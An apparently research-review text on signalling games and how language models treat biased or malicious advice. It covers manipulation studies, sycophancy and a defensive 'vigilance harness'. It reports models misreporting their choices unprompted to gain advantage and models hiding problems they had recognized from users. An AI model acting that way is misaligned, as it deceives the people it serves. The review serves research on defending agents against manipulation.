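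The free claims carried some information. A rational receiver's probability of red would have averaged 0.41 when the ball was red and 0.30 when it was blue, but guessing red made sense only above 0.5, so the claims were too weak to justify a different decision. These senders resemble the laptop seller who wants the sale whatever the truth. Against such a seller, the record and the zero-weight rule can recommend the same action. The honesty that Cai and Wang found came from senders who wanted a particular amount of exaggeration.

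People can trust messages too much even when the messages should have no effect. Fréchette and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Forsythe and others, which added messages that were free to send to a market where theory predicts no trade, with or without messages. The messages led to extra trades, partly because receivers were too trusting.

People also made better use of proof than of claims. In another condition, the computer always followed the announced policy, which the receiver could see. When senders couldn't lie, receivers' guesses correlated with the ball's color at 0.68, compared with 0.77 for rational guesses. When senders could lie, the correlation was 0.22, compared with 0.34 for rational guesses.

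### Language models as senders

AI agents may increasingly read claims written by other AI systems. Hasani Balyani and colleagues collected 39,569 messages from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3. Each model saw the same 200 states at each of five biases. The researchers scored the messages by how much of the uncertainty about the state they removed, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. The models mostly announced the state plus their bias.

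| Bias b | Score in the most informative equilibrium | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

*The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required message format too often.*

The models behaved almost the same whether the prompt told them to maximize their payoff or to be honest. Ignorance of the game doesn't fully explain their behavior either. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, while the four models without extended reasoning never did.

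The researchers also gave the models an impossible number to find out whether they were calculating the intervals or just obeying. Gemini 3.5 Flash went back to the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, but GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2%. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been fitting intervals to whatever number it received.

The models had no good reason to be vague. The receiver was a statistical program fitted to past messages and states, so it learned to undo the exaggeration. At b = 0.12, a sender that reveals everything to such a receiver loses b², or 0.0144, while one that uses the equilibrium intervals loses 0.0496. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that their results don't show what these models would do if vagueness reduced their losses.

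The benchmark also shows how a receiver that learns from a record can go wrong. The original program treated the first number in each message as a measurement, so it read "Interval 7" as 7. This made GPT-5.5's messages at b = 0.01 appear to score 0.17 instead of the correct 0.54.

In that benchmark, every sender had a known bias. Suppose instead that each sender's bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.12, and the agent doesn't know its value. If the agent subtracts the average of 0.06, its expected loss is about 0.0012, so modest differences between senders would do little harm.

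*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested 18 models in games with only two options. In the main game, where one player's gain was the other's loss, the model chose A or B and then sent a message to another player, who chose next. Without being told to deceive, all 18 models misreported their choice in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more when a lie could help them. Models that reasoned better also tended to misreport more.

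These findings are compatible with the benchmark, because a receiver can infer the truth from lies that follow a known pattern. Constant exaggeration is one such pattern, and always saying A after choosing B and B after choosing A would be another. If the sender lies half the time and the receiver can't tell when, the message gives the receiver no information about the choice.

### Algorithms that learn to talk

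Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, studied senders and receivers that, unlike language models, start without human habits of speech. They paired two simple learning programs in Crawford and Sobel's game, with six states from 0 to 1 and messages that had no meaning at first. Each program kept a running estimate of the payoff from every choice, usually made the choice with the highest estimate, and experimented less over time.

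The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases from 0 to 0.5. In most simulations, the programs settled on an equilibrium, and their communication became less informative as the bias rose. Between biases of 0.1 and 0.3, they reached the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium of this six-state game.

These programs behave much more as the theory predicts than the students or the language models do. An agent facing senders trained by trial and error against receivers that are also learning therefore has more reason to expect equilibrium behavior, and less reason to expect honesty beyond that.

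Even with learning, the receiver earned less at some biases than it would have by ignoring the sender when low states were more common than high ones. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this.

### When following a biased adviser pays

Dessein showed in 2002 that a receiver can do better by taking the action a mildly biased sender asks for than by relying on cheap talk. In the battery model, a receiver who complies is always off by the sender's bias, b, and loses b².

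Adding up the losses over the N intervals of an equilibrium gives

equilibrium loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The second term equals b² with two intervals and is larger with more. The first term is always positive, so following the sender does better than every equilibrium in which the message carries any information.

| Bias b | Loss from following the sender | Loss in the most informative equilibrium | Loss with no message |
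|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0833 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0159 | 0.0833 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.0608 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

Following the sender is better than ignoring it until b reaches about 0.29, even though a single cheap-talk message is already worthless in equilibrium at b = 0.25.

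Suppose a job could need any budget from $0 to $100,000, and the contractor always wants $5,000 more than the job needs. A client who pays what the contractor asks always overspends by $5,000. A client in the most informative equilibrium typically misses the right budget by about $12,600, and one who sets a budget without asking misses by about $28,900 (both figures are root-mean-square errors). The client who pays what the contractor asks does better because the contractor has no reason to hide what the job needs.

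A language model that repeats a biased adviser's figure is too credulous by b, the size of the bias, when judged against the record of how senders behave. It may still earn a higher payoff than a receiver in equilibrium, so an experimenter who finds this behavior has to report how large the bias was and what the model earned before concluding that the mistake was serious.

### What fixed trust costs

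Senders can exploit a receiver whose trust never changes if their bias is larger than the receiver thinks. A mildly biased sender has no reason to do this, because the receiver's estimate is already the one it wants.

In the used-battery example, most sellers might have a bias of 0.05 while others ask for an estimate of 1 whatever the truth. Following one of the others gives the agent an average loss of 1/3. If they make up more than about 24% of sellers, the agent does better by ignoring everyone than by following everyone.

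A record of past purchases has a similar weakness when sellers change their behavior. In the laptop market where sellers praise half of the bad machines, 46% of the laptops they call "good" really are good, and the agent gains on average by buying whenever that share is above 40%. Suppose it has bought 1,000 of these laptops when every seller starts praising every bad machine. Only 30% of its new purchases will be good, and it will lose an average of $50 on each. But its earlier purchases will keep the share of good laptops in its record above 40% until it has bought about 615 more and lost about $31,000 on them.

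If the agent looked only at its latest 100 purchases, it would stop after about 38 and lose about $1,900. But with so short a record, bad luck would put the average below 40% about one time in ten even if sellers hadn't changed.

Condorelli and Furlan's simulations give little reason to think sellers would be slow to find the weakness. The programs took between about 200,000 and 3.2 million rounds to settle, but that mostly reflects how slowly the researchers let them stop experimenting, and both sides were learning at once.

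A receiver that always responds to messages the same way is far easier to exploit. With six states and six messages, a sender has only 36 combinations to try, and each always gives the same payoff. A sender that knows its own payoff formula needs six trials, one for each message, to learn how the receiver responds.

Exploitation can also be slow in laboratory experiments. In Cai and Wang's longest session, receivers were about as trusting at the end as at the start, and the senders' average payoff did not clearly rise. But the senders met a different receiver each time and saw only the results of their own games. A seller that can query one model thousands of times has much better information than any of those student senders had.

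## Whether models trust less when the sender gains more

If an agent ignores every seller who stands to gain from its decision, those sellers can't exploit it, but it also gives up the advice of the honest ones. The agent can do better by discounting messages according to the seller's motive only if it can tell motives apart.

Suppose a quarter of advisers are wholly benevolent, and the rest are wholly selfish and earn a commission on one of two laptops. With the payoffs used earlier, buying what a benevolent adviser recommends gains the customer $55 on average, and buying what a selfish one recommends loses $50. If the agent judges each adviser's motive correctly with probability r, and buys only on the advice of those it thinks benevolent, it earns

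0.25 × 55r − 0.75 × 50(1 − r)

This is positive only if r is above 0.73. Perfect judgment would earn about $14 per recommendation, ignoring every sender would earn nothing, and following every sender would lose about $24. The choice between the two standards therefore depends on how well language models infer senders' motives.

People do take a sender's incentives into account. *Under the Influence*, a 2026 study mainly about AI agents, cites evidence that people find scientific research less credible when they learn it was privately funded.

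### Advice and secretly observed answers

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, began with a two-player game from earlier psychology experiments on people. The same language model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played both roles. Players had to say how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contained. Player 1 saw easy pictures, and Player 2 saw harder ones with the same answers. After making a first guess, Player 2 saw either a number that Player 1 had chosen to send as advice or Player 1's own guess, which Player 1 didn't know would be seen. Player 2 could then change its answer. In the cooperative version, both players earned a dollar if either was right. In the competitive version, only the player with more correct answers earned anything.

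Both models moved less toward advice than toward observed guesses. They also moved less when the payoffs were competitive, and the payoffs affected them more than they had affected people. The first result was easy to get because the instructions told Player 2 that an observed guess was always genuine and that advice did not have to be honest. The effect of the payoffs is better evidence of vigilance, since the models had to infer how competition would affect honesty.

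When Wu and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models moved further toward Player 1 in every condition. They moved over 60% of the way on average in three of the four combinations of model and message type, while people had moved 34% of the way toward advice and 37% toward observed guesses. The models' first guesses were right only 16% to 43% of the time and Player 1 had an easier picture, so a genuine guess deserved a lot of weight, though advice from a competitor who gains by misleading deserved little or none. The experiment shows which type of message moved the models more, but not how far either type should have moved them.

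### Four speakers and four incentives

The second experiment gave language models Oktar and colleagues' scenarios about a credit card, a house and a medicine, each with four speakers and four possible incentives. In the medicine scenario, the drug company's payment to the doctor ranged from $0 to $10,000.

The language model rated the offer from 0 (much worse than the alternatives) to 100 (much better). In separate conversations, it rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how much each incentive would matter to the speaker. Wu and colleagues put the caring and incentive ratings into the rational vigilance model and correlated its predictions with the language model's ratings of the offer.

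| Language model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
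| Gemma 3-4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

*Averages over all scenarios and prompts.*

DeepSeek-R1's average combines a correlation of 0.79 when the speaker addressed the model directly with one of −0.14 when a user described the recommendation and asked for help. The correlations of o1 and o3-mini were also lower in the second situation, by about 0.1. A purchasing agent is usually in the second situation.

This is weak evidence that reasoning itself makes models less vigilant. To save money, Wu and colleagues sampled the reasoning models only 10 times in each condition, compared with 40 or 80 times for the others. Fewer samples make the averages noisier, which can lower a correlation. They also limited those models to 750 tokens, or several hundred words, which may have been too few.

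The design also made motives easy to notice. Each prompt named the speaker and the exact payment, and the model rated all 16 combinations in one conversation, so it could compare each with the ones before. A correlation of 0.91 also doesn't show that GPT-4o reasons like a Bayesian, because the crude rule of subtracting incentive from benevolence had fitted people's individual answers as well as the Bayesian model did. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with linked rewards that separated the two explanations.

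### Sponsored videos

In the third experiment, Wu and colleagues collected 300 randomly chosen sponsor messages from YouTube videos. They used GPT-4o to replace the brand names with generic descriptions, so that the ratings could not rely on prior knowledge of a product. Three models then rated the product, how much the YouTuber gained from the deal, and how much the YouTuber cared about the viewer.

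| Language model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts naming intentions and incentives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

*Lowest and highest correlations with the rational model over four versions of the prompt.*

With 300 messages, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.1, and nine of the 12 results with ordinary prompts were no higher than that. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the YouTuber's intentions and incentives raised all 12 correlations, eight of them by a statistically significant amount. The highest was still only 0.31, about a third of what GPT-4o reached with the short scenarios.

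Message length seems to be part of the problem. With the added sentence in place, Wu and colleagues compared the shortest quarter of the messages with the longest quarter. Six of the 24 reported correlations are zero to about 15 decimal places, which real ratings almost never produce. In those cases, the fitted rational model may have made the same prediction for every message, leaving no variation to correlate. In the eight comparisons without such a value, the correlation was always higher for short messages, averaging 0.24 compared with 0.05 for long ones. Each quarter contained only about 75 messages, so no single comparison is strong evidence, and long sponsor messages may differ from short ones in ways other than length.

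### A perfect correlation with the wrong beliefs

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, regardless of their level. Comparing four receivers can illustrate this in the earlier example, where an adviser with a commission on laptop A recommends A.

| Adviser's benevolence | Correct probability that A is good | Too trusting (adds 0.25) | Too suspicious (subtracts 0.25) | Barely reacts (0.7 plus a tenth of the correct figure) |
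|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.75 |

All three mistaken receivers give probabilities that have a correlation of exactly 1 with the correct ones. Buying is profitable when the probability is above 0.4. The trusting receiver buys on the advice of all four advisers and loses $50 on average when the adviser is wholly selfish. The suspicious receiver never buys, so it misses a $55 gain when the adviser is wholly benevolent. The last receiver also buys every time, because its probabilities hardly differ between advisers and are all above 0.4.

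Fitting the rational model to each language model's own ratings hides misplaced trust, as it did with people, so Wu and colleagues say they measure internal consistency.

The difference between consistency and accuracy can be large. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news site gave a different figure, and asked again. In one condition, the models rated the site's reliability before answering the second time. The size of their revisions correlated at 0.46 with their own reliability ratings but only 0.09 with independent ones. Part of the 0.46 may come from models acting on a rating they had just written, whereas Wu and colleagues collected trust ratings in separate conversations.

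Without that rating step, the correlation with independent ratings was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model. Newer and larger models did no better, with GPT-5 scoring 0.03. These tests concern a source's reliability rather than its motives, but an agent judging motives would also have to apply what it knows about a source.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much models believe a hint in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* They gave small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)", and sampled each version hundreds of times. The change in how often a model chose X gives the likelihood ratio it implicitly assigned to the hint. In the two models they tested most fully, the ratio was typically at least 7 for the dog and higher for a professor.

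When the sender was described as "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the likelihood ratio was about 1.6, enough to raise a probability from 0.30 to 0.40. The models trusted this sender least, as they should, but its hint should not have raised their belief at all. Under equilibrium theory the ratio should be 1, which leaves belief unchanged, and under the vigilance model the hint should lower belief.

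Guo and colleagues also told the models how accurate the source was. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 361, but it multiplied them by about 4.3 in one model and 1.5 in the other. The models' beliefs, like those of the receiver in the last column of the table, move in the right direction but start too high and change too little. The models have only about two billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to larger ones.

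### Why a low correlation is ambiguous too

The poor results on sponsored videos don't prove that models believe advertisers, because the correlation can also be low when the rational predictions vary little. Suppose a model's ratings equal the rational prediction plus random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is 20/√(20² + 10²), or 0.89. If they have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation is 2/√(2² + 10²), or 0.20, even though the model is just as sensitive to motive.

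The short scenarios were designed to cover a wide range of motives, from a partner with nothing to gain to a stranger earning $1,000. Every YouTuber in the third experiment had a sponsor, so their motives may have differed much less. Sponsor messages also describe the product, which gives a reader good reason to rate one message above another. The rational model uses only the speaker's benevolence and incentive, so any use of that description counts as error.

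A better test would keep the sponsor message the same and change only what the speaker earns. It would also need products of known quality, so researchers could compare the model's belief with the right one.

### Later tests

Wu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and no one appears to have repeated their experiments on models released in 2026. In *Beyond Skepticism*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) adapt the experiments to language teaching, where a tutor may care about the student's understanding, immediate results or selling a course. They report that prompts spelling out these possible motives raise the correlation with the rational model to 0.94. But all 30 correlations they report for the same ten language models without those prompts match Wu and colleagues' figures to three decimal places. New samples on new scenarios would not produce identical figures, so the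 paper can't count as a replication.

Newer models resist false claims better. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites a benchmark of 22 models in which advanced models followed a false claim stated with authority on at most 11% of questions, while an older model did so on 80%. A model may reject a false answer because it can already produce the correct one, so this result doesn't show that the models consider the sender's motives.

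Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, use a measure that separates good judgment from general suspicion. They challenged seven models' answers, sometimes when the model was wrong and sometimes when it was right. Let H be how often a model gives in to a user who is right, and F how often it gives in to one who is wrong. Then

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance to give in: c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

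where z converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that gives in 84% of the time to right users and 50% to wrong ones has a d′ of 1, and so does one that gives in 50% and 16% of the time. Their values of c are −0.5 and 0.5, so they discriminate equally well but differ in how readily they give in.

Two versions of GPT-6 Luna had the best discrimination, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8, and gave in to wrong users in at most 25% of conversations. Llama 3.3-70B gave in to wrong users at least 96% of the time, even though it had a correlation of 0.88 with the rational model in Wu and colleagues' scenarios. The tasks are very different, and the users in these conversations had no stated incentive, but the contrast shows that a high correlation is a poor guide to how readily a model believes people.

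Basta and colleagues also told three of the models to change an answer only when a fresh check or evidence supported the change. GPT-6 Luna then gave in less often to everyone, including users who were right, and got no better at telling them from users who were wrong. The sentence about incentives in the YouTube experiment must have done more than raise suspicion uniformly, because that would leave a correlation unchanged. It could still have made the models too suspicious overall without affecting the scores.

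### Short disclosures and long advertisements

The evidence suggests that models do discount by motive when a short message names the speaker and the payment. The larger models of 2024 already ranked such recommendations much as the rational model does, and a good ranking is useful even when the ratings are too high or too low overall. An operator that records a model's ratings and how the products turned out can find that the trusting receiver in the table always rates 0.25 too high, and subtract the difference. The receiver that barely reacts is harder to correct, because multiplying its small differences by ten would also multiply any random error in them.

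In long, natural messages, ignoring a paid speaker's praise is the safer default. Wu and colleagues' results give little sign that a model's opinion of the product depends on the speaker's motive, and most sponsors pay for praise whatever the product is like. The agent can still use any facts in the message that it can check. It loses little by ignoring praise when few speakers are benevolent, as in the opening example, where even perfect judgment of motives was worth only $14 per recommendation. It loses more when most speakers are honest, as among friends recommending things they have bought.

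An operator might also shorten the long message by having one model identify who pays the speaker and how much, then giving a second model only that information and the claim. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) offers some indirect support for this method. Six models reliably spotted fabricated statistics shown on their own, but treated them as valid when combining several sources. None of these studies tested the two-step method on motives, and it would not help when the message doesn't disclose the payment.

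## Whether models act on their own judgment of bad advice

An agent that can tell good advice from bad may still fail to act on that judgment. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) measured six models' judgments of advice separately from their choices, using models released that year.

### Three tasks and an adviser with a hidden aim

In the web navigation task, the agent follows links to find a safe download of a video game demo. It has a limited number of moves and fails if it installs a virus. In the online commerce task, it picks the best of several listings for the same kind of item, such as a car or a phone, and has to avoid scams. In the code merging task, it picks one of four proposed changes to a program, some of which would open a security hole. The experiment had only four web navigation tasks and ten of each other kind.

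Before each of the agent's choices, the researchers told an adviser (GPT-5) which option to steer the agent toward or away from, and the adviser wrote a sentence or two of advice. A helpful adviser argued for the best option, and a malicious one tried to talk the agent out of it. The agent knew only that the recommendation came from "another player". In one set of 1969 Camaro listings, the malicious adviser recommended a convertible at about half the price of the others and praised the savings. The helpful adviser warned that the price was suspiciously low.

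| Model | Solved with no advice | With malicious advice | With helpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 30% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69% | 23% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73% | 25% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74% | 47% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 30% | 75% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

*Each model's figure is its average over the three tasks.*

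Malicious advice lowered scores by an average of 40.6 points compared with no advice, and helpful advice raised them by an average of 19.9 points. The score with no advice is the no-message payoff, so the 40.6-point drop is the loss from misplaced trust.

Malicious advice lowered scores by an average of 50 points in web navigation, 46 in online commerce and 26 in code merging. The drop may have been smaller in code merging because the adviser was told to argue against the best change rather than for a particular bad one. Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest drop, 10 points in code merging, and one of the two largest, 75 points in web navigation, where it solved no tasks under malicious advice. Web navigation had only four tasks, each worth 25 points, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

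### Ratings that the choices do not follow

The researchers also described the action each adviser wanted and asked the models to rate it from −1 (harmful or wasteful) to +1 (leads to the goal). The average rating was −0.47 for the malicious adviser's actions and +0.54 for the helpful adviser's. Every model rated the helpful actions higher, and the pooled ratings were also higher for those actions in every task. The models could therefore have avoided many of their losses by declining any action they would have rated below zero.

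The models' ratings were somewhat related to their choices. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 had the widest gaps between their two average ratings, and they lost the least to malicious advice. But even Gemini, which rated the malicious actions at −0.65 on average, lost 28 points.

The rating question described the proposed action but left out the adviser's arguments. The agent may have kept its low opinion of the action and taken it anyway, or the arguments may have changed its opinion. Asking for a rating after the agent had read the advice would help show which happened.

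In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models pairs of conflicting answers to the same question. The models were more likely to accept an answer that conflicted with their own when a user offered it in reply than when they compared the two side by side. Their judgment itself seems to depend on how the disagreement is presented.

In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion to the user's request in six benchmarks. This lowered the scores of five models in 29 of 30 comparisons, by up to 47% of the original score. In customer service conversations, the models recognized a problem in their private reasoning 92% of the time on average, but three Gemini models did not tell the user about it in 23% to 34% of the conversations where they had recognized it.

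When the researchers sorted the passages in which agents complied with a bad suggestion, they found that the agent most often accepted the suggestion as fact without evaluating it. This happened in 54% to 89% of the passages, depending on the model. In 2% to 19%, the agent expressed doubt and complied anyway, which looks like judgment without action. The users in these tests wanted the task done, unlike a malicious adviser, so the agents had less reason to be suspicious.

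An earlier version of Robinson and colleagues' paper, from February 2026, supports the same conclusion. The researchers tested five older models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goals. When a model could solve a puzzle alone but failed under malicious advice, it generally wrote fewer reasoning tokens than it had without advice. Grok 4 Fast was the worst of the five at resisting malicious advice, even though it solved 98% of the puzzles unaided.

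Most likely, the models can judge a suggestion when asked but often don't do so when choosing. In the three tasks, the agent was instructed to reply with only its choice, which didn't prompt it to evaluate the suggestion.

### Where the deference comes from

Robinson and colleagues suggest that models learned to defer through training on human feedback, but did not test this. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the language model should learn to agree.

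Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Let r be the reward for a response and β the strength of the training. Write M for the average of exp(βr) over all responses of one kind, either those that agree with a user's false belief or those that correct it. In odds form, their result is

odds of agreeing after training = (M for agreeing / M for correcting) × odds before

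If a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before training and the ratio is 2, it will agree 46% of the time afterward. This calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward in place of the evidence. If a model almost never agrees before training, the reward has little to amplify. Rewards that favored agreement were common in the experiments.

This shows that human feedback can increase deference, but two studies of real training runs suggest that models show much of it before that feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applied three tests of sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree with users) to three open models at each stage of training. The models' scores before preference training were at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage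 points.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate two behaviors in 13 versions of small models. The first, deferring to a claim given in the prompt with the question, was already present in every model after its first stage of training, on general text. The second, giving up an answer when a user objects to it, mostly appeared later. It was already present after the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, before any preference training.

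The agents in the three tasks read the advice before they chose and had no earlier answer to defend, which is closer to the first behavior. The advice also came from "another player", not from the user whose approval the training rewards. Human feedback is therefore probably not the main cause of the deference, though it may have strengthened it. The main tests in both studies used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the six models here. A direct test would run the three tasks on an open model at each stage of its training.

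Another explanation, which doesn't involve deference, is that models don't always act on their own judgment. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models scenarios in which a policy ruled out a possible action, and asked either whether to block the action or what to do next. The models sometimes said that an action should be blocked but still preferred to take it when asked what to do next.

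The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to push the judgment toward "block". This strongly affected the judgment but moved the choice only 1% to 4% as much as altering the choice directly. If the six newer models work the same way, training them to recognize bad advice may do little to change what they choose. In one of the three models, however, the choice shifted strongly when the change was large enough to reverse the stated verdict, which is a reason to make an agent state its verdict before it acts.

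### The remedy, step by step

Robinson and colleagues propose a "vigilance harness", a program that questions the model several times and combines the answers:

1. The first query turns the advice into one concrete plan, such as "go to page 28", which removes the adviser's arguments.
2. A second query asks the model to rate that plan from −1 to +1 without showing it the advice.
3. The program uses Bayes' rule to update its trust in the adviser, since a helpful adviser is more likely to propose a plan that the model rates highly.
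4. A separate query asks what the model would do without advice, and the program weighs that choice against the adviser's.

Suppose 80% of helpful plans and 20% of malicious ones get a rating above zero. Such a rating has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises trust from 0.5 to 0.8.

The harness also needs a figure for how capable the agent is on its own. The researchers used each agent's measured ability. When they set the figure far too low, at 0.2, the agents solved only 1.4% of tasks under malicious advice, far fewer than with no remedy. An operator therefore has to test the agent without advice before using the harness.

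The researchers compared the harness with a short warning in the prompt that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and that the agent should follow the advice only if it believed the advice was correct.

| | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with no remedy | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Advice with a warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Advice with the harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |
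| No advice | 71.2% | 71.2% |

Under malicious advice, the harness gained 36.4 points and the warning gained 18.1, but in code merging the warning added less than a point. In *XYEval*, too, the value of a general warning depended on the task. It removed Gemini 3.7 Flash's losses on command-line tasks but hardly reduced them on a benchmark of software bugs. The six newer models also played Sokoban, where the warning worked better than the harness under malicious advice. Their ratings of malicious moves were less accurate in that game.

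### The cost of too much distrust

Without the harness or the warning, helpful advice added 19.9 points to the agents' performance. The harness cut that gain by 17.2 points, to 2.7, and the warning cut it by 15.6, to 4.3. With the harness, agents mostly did what they would have done alone. Two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, did worse with the harness than with no advice, whichever adviser they had.

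Whether this price is worth paying depends on how many advisers are malicious. Call their share m. The expected scores below come from simple arithmetic on the averages above, rather than from Robinson and colleagues' own analysis:

no remedy: 91.1 − 60.5m

warning: 75.5 − 26.8m

harness: 73.9 − 7.0m

ignoring all advice: 71.2

With no remedy, heeding advice as the models now do beats ignoring it only if m is below 19.9/60.5, or about 33%. The harness beats no remedy when m is above 17.2/(17.2 + 36.4), or about 32%, and beats ignoring all advice when m is below about 39%. It is therefore the best of the four policies only between 32% and 39%, where it leads by at most about half a point. The warning is never the best policy, because it beats no remedy only above 46% and beats ignoring advice only below 16%.

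| Share of malicious advisers | No remedy | Warning | Harness | Ignoring all advice | Perfect sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85 | 73 | 73 | 71 | 89 |
| 33% | 71 | 67 | 72 | 71 | 85 |
| 50% | 61 | 62 | 70 | 71 | 81 |
| 90% | 37 | 51 | 68 | 71 | 73 |

*Expected percentage of tasks solved. An agent with perfect sorting gets the average score for helpful advice from helpful advisers and the no-advice score from malicious ones.*

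The break-even shares of malicious advisers differ widely between tasks. In web navigation, heeding advice helps only if fewer than about 8% of advisers are malicious, because the agents did well alone and helpful advice added only 4 points. Even with a helpful adviser, the harness scored below the no-advice level. The models gave helpful web navigation steps an average rating of only +0.05, so the ratings gave the program little basis for relying on them. In code merging, heeding advice helps until about 55% of advisers are malicious, and the harness is the best policy from about 40% to 83%, leading by up to 6 points. In online commerce, the harness is best from about 31% to 78%, but it leads by only about 2 points at most. In the overall average, the harness is best over only a narrow range, largely because of the web result, which comes from four tasks.

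Solve rates also weight every failure equally, although installing a virus is worse than missing a bargain. If each failure caused by malicious advice does twice as much harm as each success gained from helpful advice does good, the 33% threshold falls to about 20%.

If an operator knows roughly what share of advisers are malicious, it is currently hard to do better than a flat rule. On these averages, an agent should heed all advice if well under a third of advisers are malicious and ignore all of it if well over a third are. The main exception is code merging, where graded discounting with the harness does clearly better across a wide range of malicious shares.

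Graded discounting could eventually do much better in all three tasks. When a third of advisers are malicious, perfect sorting would solve 85% of tasks, compared with 72% for the harness. Training may close part of that gap. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that models trained only to resist persuasion became worse at accepting good arguments, while models trained to do both improved at both.

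## How models treat claims they can and cannot check

Suppose a used-car seller says in every listing that the service record is complete and the ride is comfortable. A buyer's agent can look up the first claim but not the second. If it finds that the record is complete, it should discount the first claim by 0 but still discount the second by 1, because the seller calls every car comfortable. An agent that forms one impression of the seller and discounts the whole listing by 0.5 gets both wrong. It is disputed whether language models weigh the two kinds of claim separately or do something closer to applying a single discount.

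### A game with both kinds of claim

Mahmud and colleagues built a game called MixTalk to study how AI agents handle a mix of checkable and uncheckable claims. The sender knows 12 or 24 attributes, each a whole number from 0 to 4, and the receiver has tools that can check half of them. In the used-car setting, the receiver can check the car's title and service record, but not its expected reliability. The other two settings are job applications and medical insurance claims.

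The sender chooses which attributes to state, pays a cost for each claim, and adds a short persuasive note. On some attributes it does best if the receiver's estimate is exactly right, and on the others it wants the estimate to be as high as possible. Both sides know which are which. The receiver can then buy a few checks (two to four in the small game, three to eight in the large one) before it estimates every attribute, including those the sender left out. Its payoff is

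1 − weighted error − cost of checks

Any wrong estimate counts as a full error on attributes where the two sides' interests agree, while on other attributes the error grows with the estimate's distance from the truth. If an error-free check contradicts a claim, the sender's score for persuasion falls to 0.

This penalty should make many unchecked claims credible. Suppose an honest sender expects a persuasion score of 0.6, and lying about one attribute would add 1/12, or about 0.083. If the receiver checks that attribute with probability p, the lie pays only when

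(1 − p)(0.6 + 0.083) > 0.6

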